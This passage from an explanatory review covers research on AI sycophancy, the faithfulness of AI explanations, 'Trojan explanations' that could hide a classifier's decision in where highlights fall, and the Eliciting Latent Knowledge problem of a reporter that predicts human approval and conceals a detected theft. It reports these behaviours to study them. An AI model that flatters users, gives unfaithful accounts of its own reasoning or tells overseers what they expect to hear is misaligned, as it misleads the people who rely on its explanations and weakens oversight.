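The same study tested explanations of political topics, which participants rated for how well they reflected their own views. Two models tailored their explanations more closely to a participant's politics only when they had inferred those politics correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini did so fairly accurately for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In these cases, the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is the clearest evidence that a more accurate picture of the listener can itself lead an explainer to tell people what they already think. However, explaining politics in familiar terms isn't necessarily misleading, and participants didn't rate the explanations for accuracy.

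The causes of sycophancy are less clear. A popular theory is that human raters reward flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for it in three collections of ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Among the exceptions were ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, where the margin was 23.4 points for moral claims that were wrong. Automated grading may also contribute. When the researchers trained a small Llama model with a grader that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with a grader that played those values down.

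All of these figures depend on how researchers question the models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one study where asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, and another where sycophancy depended heavily on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that every model it tests offers more considerations for the user's side than against it, but that the small increase in this imbalance since 2024 could be chance. Even chatbots that researchers deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices, so flattering explanations may affect what people do less than critics fear.

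### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Most researchers who build explanation methods for AI systems require faithfulness first and reject listener satisfaction as the goal. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, points out that ratings from human readers measure only plausibility, and that persuasive but unfaithful explanations are especially dangerous in law and medicine. He studied a program that answers questions about pictures and then explains its answers. The part that writes the explanations also receives the question and the answer, so it can produce a sensible rationale without using anything from the process that chose the answer. When he removed these extra inputs, the explanations became more faithful in their use of the text in one of his two datasets, but he found no such improvement for the pictures or in the other dataset.

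*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that an explanation can also mislead the listener when it is faithful in the usual technical sense. The paper examines programs that highlight a few words in a text and then classify the text using only those words. Researchers count the highlights as faithful because the classifier receives nothing else. But the part of the program that chooses the words could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice, for example by highlighting the beginning of a film review if it is favourable and the end if it is not. A reader would wrongly think that the classification depended on what the highlighted words said rather than where they appeared.

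Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation". To see whether it was possible, they tried to predict the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one method, the predictions were right for 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, but in some other tests they were barely better than chance. They note that this doesn't prove that the classifiers used the positions as a code. They conclude that an explanation, as the listener will understand it, must describe the real process.

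Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, give even more weight to the listener. They call an explanation successful if it leaves the listener with a *coherent* mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. The definition doesn't require correctness, and they consider faithfulness useful but not necessary. They argue that an explanation of a complex AI system probably can't be both completely faithful and readable, and that people accept each other's explanations without a guarantee of correctness. A listener who finds a contradiction asks again and adjusts their mental model, which the paper treats as part of explaining rather than as a failure.

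Coherence is a stricter goal than plausibility. GPT-5.2 gave a plausible explanation of why a self-driving car should go straight on, but the explanation stopped being coherent when researchers swapped the men and the women. A coherent explanation can still be unfaithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful, but Claude's answers alone would hardly ever contradict it.

How far coherence and faithfulness differ depends on what counts as an observation and how thoroughly people search for contradictions. If researchers may also observe what happens inside the network, the account of carrying the 1 contradicts what they see. A coherent explanation need only be plausible if nobody searches, but it would have to be close to faithful to survive a thorough enough search. Jacovi and colleagues leave the amount of searching to society or regulators. That may be reasonable for a film recommendation,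 but it overlooks listeners who have to rely on an explanation before anyone has tested it. They can't yet tell whether it is coherent, so they need it to be faithful.

Listeners also bring their own assumptions to an explanation. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people expect an AI system to make the decisions they would make, and interpret its explanations by comparing them with the ones they would give. The researchers showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image-recognition program had chosen for each. The program had mislabelled 59 of them, but 41 people who saw no explanations expected it to be correct 73% of the time.

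Another 46 people also saw a map of the parts of each picture that had most influenced the program. Further participants drew the parts that they thought would matter for each label. Yang and colleagues then predicted people's answers with Bayes' rule:

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × exp[−λ(1 − similarity)].

P(label) is how often people expected that label without a map, similarity compares the program's map with the one people drew for the label, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as the maps diverge. The formula's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86. The maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the program was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right.

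The 73% might not come from projection, since people may have heard that image recognition works well. The comparison of maps is better evidence that listeners understand an explanation through the one they would have given. It also shows a risk of developers rewarding explanations for seeming natural. A map that looks just like the listener's own drawing for the correct label will strengthen his belief that the program got the picture right, even when the program got it wrong.

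### Reporting beliefs or predicting approval

Training can create the same problem even if everyone involved wants the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a person watching the screen still sees a diamond, but the predictor may represent the theft internally because it needs to do so to predict the video.

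The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can reward it for correctly answering questions whose answers people are sure they know. But this training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person who watched the video would believe.

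The translator and the simulator give different answers only when people are wrong, so rewarding agreement with people favours the simulator. If the people marking 1,000 answers are mistaken about ten of them, a perfect translator will score 99% and a perfect simulator 100%. Asking neutral questions and checking that the answers stay the same, as Ren and colleagues did to find out what models believe, wouldn't help, because the simulator would consistently say that the diamond is there.

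Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator. One idea is to penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning takes computation. But they point out that translating a complicated predictor's internal state could take even more. These objections show that we can't tell from a reporter's record of agreeing with people whether it is a translator or a simulator. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator, because Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case.

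Suppose Mary and Bob's house has such a system, and its sensors have detected the split pipe. Bob has heard from Mary that it rained, and he asks the system why the floor is wet. A translator would tell him about the pipe, but a simulator would tell him that rain came through the hole, and Bob would mark that answer as correct.
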